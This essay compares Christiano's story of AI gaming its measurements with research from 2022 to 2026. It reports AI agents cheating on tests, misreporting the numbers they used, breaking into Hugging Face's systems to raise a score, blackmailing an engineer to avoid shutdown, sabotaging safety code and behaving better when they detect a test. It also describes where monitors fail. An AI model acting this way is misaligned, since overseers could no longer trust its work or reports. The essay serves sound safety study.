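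That is an argument, not a measurement. Researchers could settle more by penalizing an AI system only for the cheating that people catch, then counting the cheating they miss.

### More sensors

In the story, people respond to each fraud by adding more sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, tests what extra sensors can reveal. It has four text datasets, in which each text comes with several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. When every measurement indicates success, a detector has to tell whether the outcome is real or the measurements were tampered with. The best methods beat simple ones on most of the datasets but were far from perfect.

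Disagreement between sensors can be a sign of tampering. If one camera shows the diamond in the vault and another shows an empty stand, somebody may have tampered with the first camera. A detector trained on many such cases then has to recognise a case in which every camera wrongly shows the diamond, which is the situation at the end of Christiano's story. So extra sensors can help even when all of them have been tampered with, provided that such cases resemble those in which only some have.

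That benchmark included no AI system that tried to evade the detector, and Roger and colleagues wanted follow-up work to train one that takes actions and could tamper with the measurements itself. Most of the newer evidence comes from a related setting, in which AI monitors watch AI agents work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. That rate would easily have deterred the fund adviser in the earlier example, but it is an average, and an agent that can tell which of its actions nobody is watching faces a much lower risk of being caught.

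David Rein, one of METR's testers, worked inside Anthropic and found gaps in the monitoring, 80,000 Hours reported in *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Some computing jobs ran outside it, and some monitors were trivial to fool. He also found that frontier models were very bad at key parts of what they would need to do to cause serious damage. For the moment, the companies were relying partly on that weakness.

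*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the researcher who writes as peralice, describes a smaller case from November. Peralice ran Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating and found almost no cheating in most of the environments. An automated grader had flagged a few runs, and the model's account of them was so convincing that peralice first suspected the grader. But the code contained different numbers from the ones the model said it had used. This is much like the early frauds in Christiano's story, and a person could still resolve it by reading the code.

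### Which goal the systems learn

In the story, a machine trained to get a high score keeps pursuing one. This is hard to test because a system that seeks reward and a system that pursues its developers' goals behave alike in ordinary training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) described the paper.

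In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs. One copy believed that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other believed the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file and received a task that required editing it. When the model was a late training version of OpenAI's o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is strong evidence of reward-seeking in this model, though the model is now old and the task was designed to force a choice between finishing and keeping the promise.

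Other experiments fit the story less well. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming environments from the company's own training. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals of its own, none of which it needed to do to earn reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

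Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversations but not when it acted on its own. It worked better when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it did not pick up most of the other bad behaviour. So what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it interprets the rewarded behaviour. Because they had deliberately taught the model about cheating beforehand, the result shows that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour, but not how often.

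This is closer to an inner alignment failure than to the failure in Christiano's story. An AI system with the goal of undermining its overseers may act before it can give everyone a perfect report.

Good behaviour can spread as well. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* described work on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older models:

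- Examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- Adding the model's ethical reasoning to those examples brought it down to 3%.
- Examples of advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas did as well with a small fraction of the data, although the AI itself faced no dilemma in them.

In another experiment, documents about how Claude should behave and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Smaller models that started out better behaved remained so through further reinforcement learning. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

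This is some of the best experimental evidence against the story, in which machines learn only from what people score. Anthropic also concluded that the blackmail had come mostly from text the model learned from before its reward training, and that the reward training had failed to remove it. But blackmail in a fictional office is a different problem from faking a result under pressure to succeed. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits couldn't rule out a situation in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

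### How often frontier agents cheat

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments very hard to stop. According to URIBurner's summary, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

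An agent might start a small rogue deployment to get more computing resources for its current task, without any long-term plan to gain power. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's own assessment, reports that the company found no sign of unexpected coherent goals in Claude Mythos Preview. This agrees with Christiano's view that current models are focused on the task in front of them.

METR had unusually good access, but the companies could withdraw silently and redact information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

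In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get a better score. People discovered the intrusion, and the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the record of the agents' actions.

In December the safety company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The table includes further results reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

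| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures compare different models and don't track change over time, but other evidence suggests that cheating is falling. On programming problems with no honest solution, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview still did so 20.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 37.5%. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal work and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

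That would be evidence against the story if the measurements were reliable, but there are two reasons to doubt them. The first is that the rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but about 30% of the time on the benchmark peralice used, where Fable 5.2 averaged about 10%.

The other reason is that models may behave better because they recognise a test. In an environment where Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used only one environment, and called the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added line, so some of the improvement may be real. If the line has a similar effect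 in other environments, developers will have trouble telling how much of the improvement is real.

### From short tasks to an economy

Most of these experiments test one system at a time, while the story is about millions of systems that check and supply one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to testing that situation, with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

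Vaid's results suggest that a fraud could serve as an example to other machines even after people have discovered and rejected it. But these agents only read about a rejection, and nobody retrained them after one, so the experiment tests the effect of warnings, not of the penalties the story depends on.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Researchers often choose tasks where cheating is easy or is the only way to succeed, whereas a real company has customers who complain and rivals who want to expose it. For *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the project Reward Hacking in the Wild collected 3,607 public reports from users of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and rated 121 of all the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they leave out whatever users didn't notice.

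Experimenters can count cheats only if they have a better measure than the one the AI system is gaming, such as a hidden test or enough time to read the code. In the late stages of the story, nobody has a better measure. The experiments also use short tasks. METR's agents could complete work that takes a person a couple of days, while the story's most important frauds have to survive years of audits and corrections.

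## The story's economy and military compared with 2022–2026

By late 2026, much of the first half of Christiano's story had happened in computing, but very little of it had happened in factories. AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories, and companies were spending heavily on data centres, but people still ran the physical economy and could mostly explain what it was for. The story has no dates, so "not yet" in the table doesn't mean a prediction failed.

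| In the story | The record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes code | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code (May 2026) | Happened |
| AI designs new AI systems | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August 2026) | Partly happened |
| People hand skilled work to AI and judge the results | The best agent matches a professional on 41.3% of freelance projects (November 2026), up from 2.5% (October 2025) | Partly happened |
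| Robots run factories, warehouses and freight | Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and a few lorries drive themselves | Partly happened |
| Investors pour money into what may be a bubble | Four companies plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026 | Happened |
| Machines decide the financing, using AI-written audits | Executives and lenders decide | Not yet |
| The whole economy changes visibly | US output grew about 2% in 2025 | Not yet |
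| Armed forces depend on AI that they can't follow | AI helped the US strike over 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours (2026) | Partly happened |
| Fear of China discourages slowing down | The US president accepts guardrails only if they don't leave the country far behind China (November 2026) | Happened |
| Every city needs automated defences against drones | Unidentified drones have closed airports | Not yet |
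| Academics study what machines have made | Mathematicians are checking and shortening an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Partly happened |

### Software and AI research

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

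Kwa, a researcher at METR, pointed out that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend half the day coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold increase means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that needs little other work, such as quick trials of ideas they would once have skipped.

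The rate at which the models themselves are improving is a more useful measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

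Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the testers had found most informative. This leaves the public in much the same position as people in the story, who can't judge such claims because the evidence is too hard to understand, although the obstacle here was commercial secrecy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is getting harder for METR as well.

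IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's finding that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude investigated how each task was done, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings, which is fairly close to the AI-written audits in the story.

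The same report has figures on how Anthropic supervises its agents. An automated monitor stopped about one in 47,000 of their actions in August. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly the 50 most serious are sent to a person. People can still read any transcript, so they haven't lost track of what the agents do in the way the story describes, but they depend on AI to choose which ones they are sent.

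Some of Anthropic's staff already feel a little lost. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change first. In a test on old code, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

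The story also requires AI-assisted alignment research to fall short. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. This is only one experiment, but Christiano would expect its combination of an excellent score on a measurable target and a disappointing result outside it.

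### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

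Some of the rise up to July came from a better setup. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while other models were limited to $50.

The testers also tried replacing the human judges with AI judges, which ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and the only way to notice was to open the model and look at its geometry. This closely resembles the factory in the story that gets a good report from its auditors, except that the AI judges were incompetent and had no reason to collude.

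AI models still struggle with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Factories, finance and growth

The story's boom is mostly physical, with robots quickly building factories, power stations and roads, and factories mostly making parts for other factories. Robot deployments in 2024 and 2025 don't resemble this. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, almost the same number as in 2023, and more than half of them were in China. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. That spring, Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with driverless trucks, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's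 request.

Data centres are the closest match to the story. The 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The four spent about $410 billion in 2025. As in the story, nobody knows whether this is a bubble. The Next Web reported that month in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. But Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

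People disagree about whether revenue will catch up with spending, but they can follow the argument and read the accounts. Today's investors may be wrong about the future of the buildings they fund, but unlike the investors in the story, they know what the buildings do.

Ordinary firms have adopted AI more slowly than the spending suggests. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover larger firms and count any use of AI. *Firm Data on AI*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, covers nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. US output grew about 2% in 2025, less than in 2024.

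### Jobs

Christiano's story hardly mentions employment, where many people expect to feel AI's effects first. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a Burning Glass Institute report that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

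The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began when chatbots were new and could do little office work unaided, so AI probably doesn't explain the early part. Economists disagree about what comes next. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three views, that AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. It adds that all three could happen at once.

The omission matters to the plot because widespread job losses might make voters demand a slowdown while people could still carry one out. But firms that stop hiring beginners train fewer people who can later check what AI produces, so human understanding might fade sooner than in the story.

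### War, China and drones

The story includes war games but no war, whereas the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets in advance, but the pace still leaves little time for checking.

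One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision.

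In the story, a disaster this visible would lead to a thorough repair. In this case, the Pentagon had still not released its findings nine months later. The delay fits Christiano's doubt that society would be as competent as the one he described, and it didn't require any machine to hide anything.

Competition with China works much as Christiano imagined. In early November, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails on AI as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. People in Christiano's story accept safety measures on the same condition.

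Governments can still stop an AI system when they want to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company switched them off for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The models came back on July 1. But customers could use other models during the shutdown, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a country could stop its whole AI industry.

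The story's drone crisis has barely begun in reality. Drones closed Copenhagen's airport for nearly four hours in September 2025, and the police couldn't say who had sent them. Drones in the story are also hard to trace, but they are used for theft and kidnapping. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack on their own after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Engineers use AI to help design such weapons, but officials still choose which to buy, and cities manage without the automated defences they need in the story.

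### A proof that people can trust before they understand it

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge initially guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No human could read that much, but the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

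In the story, academics have stopped contributing and instead study machines that AI designed. Mathematics has moved some way in that direction, since experts now have to work out why a result is true when they already know that it is. They can still make progress, however. A version of the proof posted five days after the original had 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as many, and checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both.

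A proof checker is much harder to deceive than a camera or an audit. A camera records something outside itself, so a machine can alter the picture to hide that a diamond has been stolen. A proof consists entirely of its text, which the checker tests line by line against a short list of fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it or what they wanted. Anyone who suspects one computer can run the check on another.

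The checker might still contain a bug, which is why people ran several independent checks. The statement at the top might also not mean what people think it means, so a person has to read it and its definitions carefully. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short even though the proof is enormous.

Nobody can write down a comparably short and exact statement of "this factory does people no harm". Proofs can help with parts of the problem. For example, proving that a sensor's software follows its specification would make the sensor harder to hack. But proofs can't show that the specification covers everything people care about, which is the part Christiano worries about.

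### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan interpret the same record differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will decide how fast its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

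This explains the table rather well. Code and proofs are easy to check, and AI has advanced furthest there. Factories, hospitals and government offices need new equipment, rules and habits, and have changed less. The Remote Labor Index fits this view least well, since clients' projects are fairly open-ended and the best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months. But a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends when the client accepts it. An employee has to work out what needs doing, and Epoch AI's test suggests that models still struggle with that.

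If the three are right, people will have more time to understand each change, which would make the story's ending less likely. But slow adoption in offices doesn't necessarily slow AI research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. AI might become far more capable inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looks much as it does now, as in the laboratory takeoff that Christiano has come to take seriously.

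### Predictions that others made too

Most of the items marked "happened" are weak evidence for the story, because people with quite different expectations predicted them too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, also has AI automating AI research, a rush to build data centres and a race with China. It includes dates, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that research is speeding up several months ahead of those dates.

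Sceptics of that scenario expect large effects too. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) allows for an economic impact comparable to the internet's, with AI still failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

Such a match is only weak evidence for the story. Suppose an investment boom was 90% likely if the story was right, and 80% likely if a rival forecast, in which people stay in control, was right. Seeing the boom would then multiply the odds in favour of the story by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which would raise odds of one to four to about one to three and a half.

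Christiano deserves some credit for being early. He published the story in April 2021, two months before GitHub previewed Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, and four years before *AI 2027*. But this credit is for foreseeing powerful AI, which the optimists of 2021 also foresaw. The fake picture of the 3D model supports his particular argument more directly.
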